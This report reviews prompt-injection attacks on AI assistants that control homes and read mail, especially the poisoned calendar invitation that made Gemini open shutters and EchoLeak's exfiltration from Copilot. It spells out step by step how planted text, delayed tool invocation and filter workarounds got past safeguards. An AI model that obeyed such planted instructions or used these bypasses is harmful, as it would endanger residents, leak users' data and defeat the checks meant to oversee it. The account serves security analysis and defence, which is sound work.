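The team acknowledges that the test set is small and that it ran most configurations only once. A single clip changes the unsafe-action rate by about seven percentage points. Only three scenes involve speech or text from a screen. The team also based its scripts on known smart-home failures rather than searching for wording that would defeat a particular model. The results are more useful for showing how often models ignore genuine requests than for estimating how well they resist a determined attacker.

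### Device names, logs and camera summaries

An assistant that controls a home needs information about it. When someone asks the assistant to turn off the lights, the software may give the model a list of devices with their names, rooms and current states. Other requests may add sensor readings, activity logs or written summaries of camera footage. All of this enters the model's context, and outsiders can influence some of it.

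Device names are free text. A former partner who still has access to the household's account could put an instruction in the name of a lamp, and the assistant might read it every time it looks up the lights. The attacker needs access to the account at some point, which rules out most strangers. Logs may be easier to reach. If a router records the names of phones that join the Wi-Fi, for example, a guest can add text to the log by renaming their phone.

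Camera summaries could let a stranger feed text to a home assistant. Someone might hold a sign up to a doorbell camera, and the model that describes the footage might include the sign's words in its summary. If the assistant later reads that summary, it receives those words as part of a report from the household's own camera, perhaps with nothing to show that a stranger wrote them.

A temperature reading can be false, even though it is only a number and cannot contain an instruction. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that heating a sensor with a laser could produce false signals, and an assistant that keeps the house comfortable might respond by changing the heating. An ordinary thermostat has the same weakness, so the problem is not specific to language models.

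These attacks are plausible because of how assistants assemble their context, but *PromptShield Home* does not test them. A product's risk depends on how much of this data reaches the model and whether the software removes free text first. For example, a manufacturer could give the model a fixed identifier for each lamp instead of the name someone typed.

### Consumer products and research models

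The ultrasound, laser and self-command attacks all worked on commercial products, but the experiments predate the language-model versions of these assistants, and some of the hardware is now old. Replacing the software with a language model does not change the microphone, so a speaker that accepted laser commands before an upgrade may still accept them afterwards. Newer devices may have better microphones, which these experiments did not test.

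The evidence for injection through sound and images comes from research conditions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used open-source models, and *PromptShield Home* used recorded clips and proposed actions instead of a working commercial assistant. Neither study shows that a television can get Alexa+ or Gemini for Home to carry out an attacker's instructions. However, Gemini has followed planted text that entered its context in the calendar and notification attacks. Spoken text could plausibly have the same effect, unless the product handles it differently.

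### Speaker recognition as a partial answer

Speaker recognition compares a voice with samples from the people who live in the home. It could stop an assistant from obeying a television or a stranger at the window, but Sugawara and colleagues found that it was off by default on smart speakers. Even with it on, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from unknown voices but still unlocked doors for them. A stricter rule could be inconvenient for households that want guests to be able to use the speaker.

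Phones were stricter, but they checked the speaker's voice only for the wake word. An attacker could play a recording of the owner saying "Hey Siri" and add a command in any voice. Synthetic speech also worked. Among 18 English voices from a text-to-speech service, Sugawara and colleagues found a match for the owner's voice on all four phones and tablets they tested. In the DolphinAttack experiments, 35 of 89 synthetic voices activated an iPhone trained on a different voice.

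Some products require a spoken PIN for sensitive actions, but someone nearby can overhear it. Alexa allowed only three wrong attempts, while one smart lock that Sugawara and colleagues tested allowed unlimited guesses, so a program could try every four-digit code in 36 hours.

Esposito and colleagues propose training speaker recognition on both live voices and recordings played through loudspeakers, so that it can reject strangers and replayed speech. That would make most of the acoustic attacks harder. It would not help when a resident is talking to someone else, because the voice is genuine. It also would not help when the instruction is on a sign or in a device name, because there is no voice to check, or when a resident asks about the lights and the assistant finds an attacker's text in the answer.

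## How a calendar invitation came to open a window

Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks on Gemini to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August. They staged the best-known one in an apartment in Tel Aviv. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the lights going out and the smart shutters over four living-room and kitchen windows rolling up at the same moment, though the residents had not requested or scheduled either.

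The paper describes opening the windows, and the team used the same wording in its command to Google Home. But WIRED reported that the shutters moved, so the glass behind them may have stayed closed.

The researchers think this might be the first hack of a generative AI system with physical consequences, according to BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini*. The claim covers only generative AI; Esposito and colleagues had switched off lights through an older Alexa speaker three years earlier.

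### The design Google relied on

Gemini's orchestrator was a general-purpose model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. Google placed two restrictions on the agents to which it handed tasks:

- **No agent could start another.** Only the orchestrator could call an agent, so the calendar agent had no means of calling the Google Home agent.
- **Each agent kept its own context.** The orchestrator saw an agent's final output but not the material the agent had worked through to produce it, and the other agents saw neither.

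These restrictions make sense if the danger is an agent that follows planted text. If the calendar agent obeys a malicious event title, it might delete a meeting, but it cannot access the heating or the mail because it has only calendar tools. The damage stays within the service that the text came from.

### From the invitation to the shutters

The attack took the following course:

1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation. Its title contains an instruction to operate a device in the home, along with a condition: wait until the user makes a polite reply.
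2. The invitation goes onto the victim's calendar and has no effect yet.
3. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator plans a single task and calls the calendar agent, exactly as it should.
4. The calendar agent fetches the events and returns them to the orchestrator, with the planted title among them.
5. The title is now in the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator does not call Google Home, because the condition has not yet come true. The victim gets an answer about the week's events.
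6. The victim says "thanks".
7. The orchestrator processes this remark together with everything before it in the conversation. The condition is now true, so the orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, and the shutters go up.

To control the boiler or the lights, the researchers only had to change the command in the invitation's title. They also varied the trigger, so that any of a few common pleasantries set off the home devices and almost any English word of three or more letters deleted a calendar event. A victim who closed the conversation without replying would have avoided the attack that time, but the invitation would still be there the next time they asked about their calendar.

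### Where the isolation failed

The isolation failed when the calendar agent returned its answer. A private context can keep an agent's working material away from other agents, but the agent still has to share its answer. In this case, the answer was a list of event titles, one of which a stranger had written. An agent that returned only free and busy times would not have passed on any instruction, but it could not have told the user what the meetings were.

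The text also reached the orchestrator, the only component allowed to call every agent. The instruction could have done little inside the calendar agent, but from the orchestrator it could affect the whole system.

Both of Google's restrictions held. The calendar agent never called the Google Home agent, and neither agent had access to the other's context. The calendar agent returned text, as it was supposed to, and the orchestrator made a call it was allowed to make. The restrictions controlled which component could call which, but not whose words could lead to a call.

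### Why the instruction waited for "thanks"

The planted title told the orchestrator to wait before opening the windows, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that a delay bypassed a further safeguard in Gemini.

In November 2023, Rehberger tested Bard, as Gemini was then called, by planting instructions in an image and asking the assistant to analyse it. The instructions caused Bard to call several tools, including those for flights and hotels, but not the one that opens the user's mail and documents. He inferred that once untrusted content entered the conversation, Google blocked the sensitive tools for the rest of that turn (the user's message and the assistant's reply). This explanation fits the assistant's behaviour well.

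Rehberger published a way around this in 2024 in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He sent an email containing an instruction for Gemini to carry out at the user's next request. Gemini summarised the email without opening anything. When the user asked something else, it searched their files for a document about cats and displayed the contents. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation, and Brodt and colleagues credit him with introducing it.

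The delay worked because the block applied only to the turn in which the outside text arrived. When the user later said "thanks", the only new text was the user's own, so the block did not apply, even though the planted title was still in the context.

Brodt and colleagues explain it using a more general defence called plan-then-execute. The system plans every step from the user's request before it reads anything written by outsiders, and it cannot add steps afterwards. When the user asks about their calendar, the system plans to fetch the events and report them, and it does only that. But when the user says "thanks", the system makes a new plan, and this time the planted text is already in the orchestrator's context when planning begins.

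The trigger also makes the call look as though the user had asked for it because, as Rehberger explains, the model treats the reply as the user's direct instruction to go ahead. A common courtesy makes a good trigger because the user says it without prompting and attaches no meaning to it.

Rehberger recommends a stricter rule under which, once untrusted text has entered the conversation, the user should have to confirm every sensitive tool call, however many turns later it comes. That would cover the gap, but someone who asks about their day and then asks for the lights to be turned on would have to confirm that request. Since mail, calendars and shared files all contain text written by strangers, many useful conversations would fall under the rule within a question or two.

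The delay also helps the attacker by hiding the cause. When the shutters move, the user has just thanked the assistant and may have no reason to connect the movement with an invitation that arrived days earlier.

### What Google knew before 2025

Rehberger had told Google about delayed tool invocation in November 2023, about 15 months before Nassi and colleagues submitted their report. At the time, he judged the effect on Gemini to be limited. The assistant could fetch a private document into the conversation, but Google had already blocked the known method of sending it to an attacker, which used images that the assistant displayed. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to send data out, or if Google added tools that could write or change things.

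Google's response at this stage focused on preventing data extraction. According to Techzine, the company restricted Gemini's ability to display certain links, then took no further steps against the delay itself because there was no longer a known way to extract data. That is a defensible use of engineering time as long as an assistant can only read data. It became much less defensible once Gemini could control a boiler, because an attacker who wants to turn on the heating does not need to extract anything.

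Rehberger later used the technique on Gemini's long-term memory, a feature called Saved Info that stores facts about the user for later conversations. He describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). Gemini summarised a document about Albert Einstein that contained planted instructions, and the summary ended by offering to tell the user more. When the user accepted, Gemini saved several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

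He reported this to Google in December 2024, and the company rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The rating had some basis, since the victim has to bring in a malicious document and keep talking to Gemini, which shows a notice whenever it saves a memory. But Google considered the memory feature in isolation. A few months later, the same technique, applied to a different tool, opened the shutters in Tel Aviv.

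### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort the attacks on Gemini into five classes, according to what the planted text gets the assistant to do.

| Class | What the planted text achieves | A demonstrated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | It changes Gemini's replies within one conversation | Google Assistant read out an abusive message to a user who had asked about meetings |
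| Long-term memory poisoning | It adds an entry to Saved Info, which affects later conversations | Gemini stored a false age and false beliefs about the user (Rehberger's demonstration) |
| Tool misuse | It gets the agent that read the text to use another of its own tools | The calendar agent deleted an event at random |
| Automatic agent invocation | It gets the orchestrator to call a different agent | The Google Home agent opened the windows |
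| Automatic app invocation | It gets Gemini to open another app on the phone | Zoom joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user |

The classes are not alternatives. Short-term context poisoning is how the attacker gets in, and each of the other four builds on it.

The distinction between tool misuse and automatic agent invocation matters most for the design of an assistant. To delete a meeting, an attacker needs only the tools of the agent that read the invitation. Perfect isolation between agents would not have prevented the deletion, because the calendar agent can legitimately delete events. To open a window, the attacker has to get text from the calendar agent to the orchestrator, which isolation was supposed to stop.

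Even the mildest class of attack was unpleasant. In one demonstration, the assistant read aloud an abusive message that included a false medical diagnosis and a wish for the user's death. In another, Gemini answered a user's thanks by recommending an investment in a Kickstarter project and linking to its page.

### From one agent or app to another

In conventional hacking, lateral movement means using one compromised machine or account to reach others. Brodt and colleagues apply the term to assistants and describe two forms that occur on a single device. In cross-agent movement, text that came in through one agent causes the orchestrator to run another, as happened with the calendar and Google Home. In cross-application movement, the attack extends beyond the assistant and uses other apps on the phone.

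The second form relies on Gemini's Utilities agent, which can open apps and web addresses on Android. The chain is the same as before until the user says "thanks". The orchestrator then calls the Utilities agent to open an address the attacker chose.

If the address belongs to a Zoom meeting, Zoom opens and the victim's camera starts streaming to the attacker. Nassi and colleagues did this with an invitation and with an email. If the address belongs to a website, the phone's browser visits it, and the website receives the phone's IP address, a number that identifies its internet connection and gives a rough location. The visit could also download a file onto the phone.

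The camera access in the Zoom attack belonged to Zoom, which needs it for ordinary calls. A user checking what Gemini's own agents were allowed to do could easily miss this risk, because video streaming was not among their functions. An assistant that can open other apps on a phone can in effect do whatever those apps are allowed to do as soon as they open.

This class of attack worked only on Android, because it depends on the operating system letting the assistant launch other apps. Nassi, Cohen and Yair's project website lists the iPhone app among the products they could inject instructions into. iPhone users were therefore vulnerable to some of the other classes of attack, but Gemini could not start Zoom on their phones.

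Brodt and colleagues find five of the seven stages in their model of how such attacks develop in the calendar attack. It enters through the invitation, gets past a restriction by delaying, persists because the invitation stays on the calendar, spreads to other agents and apps, and then does its damage. It lacks the other two stages because it does not explore the system and the attacker cannot send it new instructions.

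The rating is useful mainly as a list of places where a defender could break the chain. It is not an independent assessment, since Nassi co-wrote both papers. The boundaries between stages are also not always sharp, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they discuss delayed invocation as a way of evading defences on entry, but their table of incidents counts it as privilege escalation.

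### Which scenarios the team demonstrated

The abstract of the 2025 paper promises demonstrations of 14 attack scenarios. The body of the paper is more careful, and on its account the team carried out 11 of them:

- two that changed Gemini's replies (the abusive message and the investment advice)
- one that deleted or added calendar events
- three that operated the windows, the boiler and the lights
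- five that opened other apps, to download a file, locate the user, stream video, and copy out the titles of meetings and the subject of an email.

The team argued for the other three from related evidence:

- **Phishing.** The investment attack had put a clickable link in front of the user. The same method could display a link to a fake login page, and people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message. The argument is strong on the technical side. Whether users would type in their passwords is a separate question, which the team did not test.
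- **Disinformation through long-term memory.** The paper relies on Rehberger's work here and does not repeat it.
- **A worm.** Having copied out an email's subject, the team reasoned that an attacker could also collect the addresses of the victim's contacts and send the same malicious email to them. This is the weakest of the three, because it joins several steps that nobody had run together against Gemini.

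The six scenarios in the app class (the five demonstrated and the worm) apply only to Android. The team ran the home-control demonstrations in the Gemini mobile app and deleted calendar events through the web version.

The number of exploits varies slightly between accounts. Nassi and colleagues reported 15 when they presented the work at the CODE BLUE conference later in 2025. The difference may arise only because the paper counts deleting and adding events as one. The paper's text for the lights attack also repeats the command for the windows. This looks like a copying error, and WIRED's description of the lights going out suggests that the attack itself worked.

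The researchers ran all the experiments on their own Gemini accounts. This was ethically right, since they were filming people through their phones and operating a real home, but it limits what the results can show. The team knew which devices the apartment contained, whereas a stranger would have to guess a command that the victim's Google Home recognises. The person saying "thanks" also knew what would happen. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so the videos show that each attack can work but not how often it does.

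Google's response is the best outside evidence that the attacks were real. The company reran the team's prompts and variations on them, and changed the product as a result.

### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings, with videos, through Google's reward programme for security flaws and alerted several employees directly. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the team online on 6 March. The 90 days ended in late May, but the researchers waited longer to disclose their findings. On 26 June, Google sent a statement to include in the paper. The team demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Nassi and colleagues also gave a talk at the DEF CON conference on 10 August.

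Google's statement names three main changes:

- **Confirmation prompts.** Gemini now has to ask the user before potentially risky operations, including those that involve Workspace data, several apps at once or the control of devices.
- **Stricter handling of web addresses.** Google improved the detection of suspicious links so that Gemini can remove them.
- **A content classifier.** Google later improved this filter to stop SafeBreach's notification attacks.

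The three defenses act at different points in the chain. The classifier could catch the planted title as the calendar agent returns it. A confirmation prompt would come between "thanks" and the call to Google Home, so it is the only one aimed at the delay. The handling of web addresses applies to the attacks that went through the browser, not to the one on the shutters.

Google said it had deployed these defences to all users before the public disclosure. Some were already in preparation. Andy Wen, a Google security manager, said the research had sped up their introduction, according to ChannelNews' *Gemini AI Hijacked via Google Calendar in Smart Home Attack*. Nassi and colleagues write that the defences Google listed that June were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

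In its statement, Google describes the techniques and scenarios as "theoretical". That would be fair for the phishing and worm scenarios, but it is hard to defend for attacks that the team ran on the live product and recorded on video. Google also thanks the researchers in the same statement for helping it shut down a novel attack. If Google meant that nobody had used the attacks against real victims, that is a separate claim, which the researchers had not disputed.

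Wen did not present the changes as a permanent solution. Engadget reports that he told WIRED the problem would be "with us for a while". *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Miggo's calendar attack had got past Gemini's defences by January 2026. Delayed invocation may also have reached a home device again after the fixes. *Delayed Tool Invocation*, a set of machine-generated notes on Rehberger's work at ai-era.pages.dev, describes him making a Google Home speaker say a sentence of his choosing. Such notes can easily contain errors, so the claim needs confirmation from Rehberger's own account or from Google.

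## Harm inside the home

When an assistant has access only to mail and calendars, an injected instruction can leak, delete or forge information, and most of the harm falls on the account holder. If the assistant also controls a home, a stranger can use injected text to turn on the heating or open a window, which affects whoever is inside. Nassi and colleagues needed only an email address to do this, whereas a burglar had to come to the house and a hacker needed a password or a flaw in a device.

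The table separates what researchers have made assistants do from what might happen as a result. All the demonstrations with planted text used versions of Gemini that Google has since changed.

| Device | Demonstrated through an assistant | Possible with the access assistants have | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and shutters | Opening them | Opening them while everyone is out | A burglary through the open window |
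| Locks | Unlocking for an unknown voice, on older speakers | Unlocking because of planted text, if the product allows it | A burglary through the unlocked door |
| Heating and boilers | Turning on a boiler | Turning the heating off, or far up | Injury to a frail resident |
| Lights and blinds | Switching lights | Switching them repeatedly at night | Using them to find out whether anyone is home |
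| Cameras | Streaming from a phone through Zoom | Asking what a security camera has recorded | Watching a home through its own cameras |
| Speakers | Reading abuse aloud | Playing loud music at night | Lasting psychological harm |

### Windows and locks

To take advantage of a window opened by such an attack, a burglar would have to be nearby and know the address, and the home would need motorised windows or shutters within reach of the ground. The burglar would also have to wait outside without knowing when the window would open. In the attack on Gemini, the command ran when the user said "thanks", which could happen at any hour and, since the assistant runs on a phone, from anywhere. The resident might well be in the room when the window opened. SafeBreach's later attack through notifications could also schedule recurring tasks, which might let an attacker set the time in advance.

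Nassi and colleagues rate the safety impact of an opened window as "severe", one step below life-threatening, because a burglar could climb in. They rate the privacy impact higher, as "critical", because someone could photograph the resident. The privacy rating seems too high, because a photographer would need to be outside with a clear view, whereas live video from the victim's phone, which gets the same rating, would not require that.

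The team did not demonstrate unlocking a door, though it names this as something a burglar might want and lists locks among the devices that Gemini's Google Home agent can control. The evidence that an assistant will unlock a door for an attacker comes from the older experiments with injected voice commands.

### Heating, boilers and lights

Nassi and colleagues estimate that a boiler or lights left on would cost the user less than $100. There is some loss because a user who is away may not notice for hours or days.

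The paper rates the safety impact of the boiler attack as "moderate" because it hardly changes the user's surroundings. This is reasonable for a healthy adult, who will notice a hot room and turn the heating down, but it assumes that the victim is the person who uses the assistant. A baby or someone with dementia may be unable to respond if the heating goes off on a winter night or stays on during a heatwave. Many heating systems have built-in limits, and nobody has shown an injury of this kind, but the danger depends much more on who is in the room than the rating suggests.

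An attacker who controls only the lights can do little damage. They could turn the lights on at three in the morning and watch whether anyone turns them off, or turn them off to make an occupied house look empty. Both ideas are conjecture, and both require someone to be in the street. A burglar would learn more from a calendar entry for a family holiday.

### Cameras and speakers

The Zoom attack is the clearest demonstration of surveillance. Nassi and colleagues suggest that a celebrity's obsessive fan or an enemy who wants footage might use it. But the camera shows only what the phone is pointing at, and a user holding the phone will probably see Zoom open. A fixed camera in a bedroom or hallway would reveal more, though the team did not get planted text to operate one.

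An abusive spoken message can hurt the listener directly, whereas tampering with windows or a boiler hurts someone only if something else happens too. In the demonstration, the assistant read out a false diagnosis and wished the user dead. Nassi and colleagues rate the safety impact of this attack as moderate, the same as the boiler attack's. The researchers wrote their message for a test, but someone who knew the victim could write a far more hurtful one, for example by mentioning a recent death in the family. Children in the room would hear it too.

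### How much can be undone

People often reply that most home actions are easy to reverse, and Nassi and colleagues partly agree. They rate the disruption from the windows, boiler and lights as minor because the user can undo each action without special effort. They also recommend that assistants report every action they take and offer a button to reverse it.

Undoing an attacker's change works well for lights. It works less well for heating, because someone first has to notice the change and have access to the controls. It does not work for video calls or abusive messages, because ending the call does not take back what the attacker has seen, and the victim has already heard the message.

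An assistant could in principle notice when something in the home is wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on 4,400 samples of normal and abnormal conditions in a smart home. Some samples were snapshots of 62 devices, with faults such as a heater and an air conditioner running together or a door left unlocked while the user was away. Others were sequences of events, such as a tap running for too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 66.1% of the snapshots and 57.8% of the sequences correctly. Models that recognised a problem often gave the wrong cause.

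The researchers created the abnormal samples artificially, and newer models may do better. But detection would probably be harder during an attack than in this test, because the model would have the attacker's text in its context while judging an action that text had caused.

Vendors also restrict control of locks, as Google does for outside agents. This limit is sensible, but it does not cover a ground-floor window or a garage door, which can let a burglar in just as well. A better rule would cover any device that opens the home.

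### Partners, former partners and housemates

Someone who lives or used to live with the victim avoids most of the difficulties a burglar faces. They know the address and probably the victim's email address and phone number. Some have a motive, and they may also know which devices are in the home, what those devices are called and when the victim is home.

Domestic abusers already use ordinary access to smart homes to spy on and harass their victims. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 17 people who support victims and three survivors. The participants described 39 cases, ranging from spying with hidden GPS trackers to harassment with thermostats and light bulbs. The paper also cites news reports of abusers who turned off the heat in winter, made lights flicker or blasted music. An attacker who controls an assistant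 could do much the same.

Victims in these cases had trouble proving what was happening, partly because the devices rarely showed signs of misuse. Stopping it was almost impossible for those still living with the abuser. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri and Ben Salem, 2020), a review of earlier research, concludes that smart homes make partner abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser.

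An abusive partner who still has the app can turn off the heating without prompt injection. Stephenson and colleagues point to earlier research showing that whoever installs the devices has the most control over them and may deliberately limit other residents' access. Injection would be more useful to a former partner who has lost that control. Victims who leave often try to cut digital ties, for example by changing passwords and removing the abuser from shared accounts. The abuser can still send an invitation or a message, which the victim's assistant may read unless the victim has also blocked the abuser.

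Prompt injection could leave more evidence than ordinary misuse, because a planted invitation stays on the calendar with its text and the sender's address. It could also make the victim's position worse, because the activity log might show only that the victim's assistant turned off the heating after the victim spoke to it. That would help an abuser who wants the victim to doubt their own memory.

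This argument rests on motive and opportunity, and no documented case supports it. Stephenson and colleagues finished their interviews in April 2023, when indirect prompt injection was just emerging. They also recruited participants through eight American support organisations, so their study shows what kinds of abuse occur but not how common they are.

More recent evidence comes from Brodie, who leads training in the technology-facilitated and economic abuse team at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. Brodie's *Lessons from the Frontline* describes abusers who manipulate smart bulbs and covertly use smart assistants. Survivors often tell the team that they feel "paranoid" or "uneasy" at home but cannot identify the abuser's methods.

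Brodie also cites a 78% rise in referrals to the team, but this figure covers more than smart-home abuse. Family Law's *Refuge reports sharp rise in technology-facilitated and economic abuse referrals* (2026) gives the totals as 542 in one year and 967 in the next. Cases involving economic abuse rose from 198 to 414, about half of the total increase, and Refuge draws particular attention to debts from car finance. The remaining cases cover technology of every kind. Brodie says reports of hidden surveillance and misused home devices continue to grow, but gives no separate figure for them.

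### Residents who never agreed

In the interviews for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), no participant raised concerns about abuse by other people in the household. The researchers warn against being reassured by this, because people at risk at home are less likely to volunteer for such a study. Manufacturers that rely on volunteers to test their products could miss the same people.

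Prompt injection also puts children, guests and carers at risk, who may be on good terms with the account holder but have no say over the assistant. They did not choose to connect it to the mail or the heating, and they often cannot see its settings or history. A carer might find that a patient's room has become very cold, but not have the app or know that an assistant was involved. A guest might appear in a video call that neither they nor the host started.

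Confirmation prompts do not fully solve this, because they go to the account holder, who may be at work. If the account holder approves an unclear request, the people at home are the ones affected. A manual wall control would help them more, provided that it overrides the assistant.

### Switching many homes at once

An attacker who controlled appliances in enough homes might be able to disturb the electricity supply. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated this with air conditioners, water heaters and other appliances that use a lot of power. Grids can store little electricity, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. A sudden rise in demand can cause a blackout in two ways:

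- **Falling frequency.** The extra load slows the generators, which lowers the frequency of the supply. If it drops too far (below 58.2 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, in the simulation), safety equipment disconnects the generators, and the shortage gets worse.
- **Overloaded lines.** Even if the generators keep up, the additional power may overload a transmission line. When that line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then fail as well.

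The researchers assumed that an air conditioner uses 1 kW and a water heater 5 kW. Demand on Poland's grid peaked at 21 GW in summer 2008, so a 1% rise would be 210 MW, the amount 210,000 air conditioners use.

| Simulated change in demand | Grid model | Appliances needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% rise | Nine-node benchmark, 315 MW | 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters | All generators disconnect |
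| 1% rise | Poland, summer 2008 | 210,000 air conditioners | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power |
| Up in some places, down in others | Poland, summer 2008 | 80,000 air conditioners | 77 lines fail and 85% of demand loses power |
| 5% rise at peak hours | Poland, summer 2004 | 1 million air conditioners | Operating costs rise by up to about 20% |

The first result is less alarming because the benchmark grid is tiny. A 30% rise on the Polish grid of 2008 would have required 6.3 million air conditioners. The second result is more worrying, but it depends heavily on how close the lines already are to their limits. When the researchers applied the same 1% rise to the Polish grid of 2004, one line failed and nobody lost power.

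These simulations all assume that the attacker already controls a botnet (a large set of hijacked devices) and that every device in it is on the target grid. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully model the grid's protections, so the cascading failures they simulated may be the worst case. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce.

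*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) added the missing protections and simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. When the frequency falls, the grid automatically cuts off selected groups of customers, but spares places such as hospitals, to keep the generators running. Attacks using more than 8 million air conditioners could split the grid into separate parts or cause controlled power cuts, but a complete blackout was very difficult to achieve.

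The grid's protections are weaker against an attacker who chooses where to switch devices on. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) confirmed that switching on devices everywhere rarely works, but found that an attacker could do much better by using public data to target the grid's weakest points at a given time. On a 39-node model of the New England grid, only the best five or six of 9,139 possible three-node targets gave reasonable success rates. This version of the attack needs fewer devices but more knowledge of the grid, and it still requires a botnet.

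Nobody appears to have shown an attack of this kind through AI assistants. Soltan and colleagues mention Amazon Echo and Google Home as possible ways to reach appliances, but tested neither. Nassi and colleagues turned on one boiler, but they describe the effort of scaling up their attacks as negligible, since the attacker only has to send more invitations.

Sending the invitations would be cheap, but getting the appliances to start together would be difficult. If one invitation in a hundred worked, an attacker would need to send 21 million to people on the Polish grid to switch on 210,000 air conditioners. Each would start only when its owner thanked the assistant, so the extra demand would build up over hours or days, and some owners would turn their appliances off. To attack the grid's frequency, all of the extra demand must arrive within seconds. Scheduled tasks might solve the timing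 problem, but Google would still have a good chance of spotting millions of similar invitations. Hijacking the devices directly is probably easier. The Mirai botnet took over about 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices within months, helped by easily guessed default passwords.

Route Fifty reported in 2019 that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered attacks on the grid through household devices unlikely but thought the risk could grow. Prompt injection may threaten the grid more directly through the assistants that grid operators use. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, cites concerns about prompt injection in grid control rooms, where an attacker might have to mislead only one assistant.

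## Theft of data from mail, calendars and files

An intruder normally has to log in as an authorized user to read a company's confidential files, but an office assistant is already logged in. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, searches with the employee's permissions, and the company's access controls check only those permissions, not who wrote the text that prompted the search. An outsider who gets text into the assistant's context can therefore use it to fetch documents the outsider isn't authorized to see. To steal them, the outsider also needs a way to receive them.

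### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an assistant that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

Security researchers use the term exfiltration for moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it. An assistant that reads strangers' email but cannot send anything out cannot leak the user's files, though it might still give a false answer or delete a meeting.

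A scheduling assistant can meet all three conditions with access to only a calendar. It reads untrusted content in the invitations that other people send. It can see private data in the rest of the calendar, which might include a clinic appointment, a job interview or a meeting about redundancies. It can send that data out by creating events and inviting people to them. This last ability is hard to remove, because arranging a meeting means telling someone else something about a private calendar.

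Willison lists more than a dozen products where this combination had caused problems, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. He writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. The assistant is still just as likely to follow planted text after such a fix, so an attacker only needs to find another route.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

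In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could steal data from Copilot by sending an email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

The attack works because a web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's server can record the whole address whenever a browser requests it. Anything the assistant puts in the address therefore reaches the attacker, even if there is no page to show.

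1. **Entry.** The attacker emails an employee from any address. The planted instructions read like a request to a colleague, and Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection does not recognise them.
2. **Trigger.** The employee later asks Copilot about some work matter. Copilot looks for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that touched on many common office topics.
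3. **Data reached.** Following the instructions, Copilot picks out the most sensitive information in its context.
4. **Way out.** Copilot's answer includes an image whose address contains that information. The employee's browser requests the image automatically.

Two safeguards should have stopped the last step. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed another way of writing them. The browser also loaded images only from approved sites. The researchers got around this by sending the request to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which then fetched the attacker's address. Their earlier versions of the attack needed more from the victim, who had to click a link in one and accept an invitation to a SharePoint site in another.

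Copilot's context could contain the conversation so far and anything it had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. It would not contain everything the employee could open, so someone who asked about holiday leave would probably have exposed less than someone who asked about a planned acquisition.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the company rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they did not need to act. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

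The advisory supports the central claim that an outsider could use Copilot to obtain information. Other claims come only from the researchers who found the flaw. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. But an employee who never used Copilot would have been safe, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in *EchoLeak* that the victim uses it at least occasionally. Their case study clearly reconstructs the attack, but it draws on Aim's account and does not provide independent confirmation.

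Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in general use. Willison's list makes that hard to accept, and "weaponised" is a strong word for a flaw that nobody is known to have used against a victim. Ravia's narrower claim holds up better. In earlier attacks, the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious content, or the attacker could extract only certain data, but EchoLeak had neither limit.

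Aim calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. This is a form of the confused deputy problem specific to assistants. The term could help defenders because it directs attention to where text came from and what data it led the model to use, rather than to suspicious wording, which attackers can easily change. Aim also had a commercial reason to promote the term, since it was selling a product to detect such violations.

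### Miggo's calendar finding

The attack on Gemini that Miggo published in January 2026 needed no link, image or outside web address. The instructions were in the description of a calendar invitation and took effect when the user asked about their schedule.

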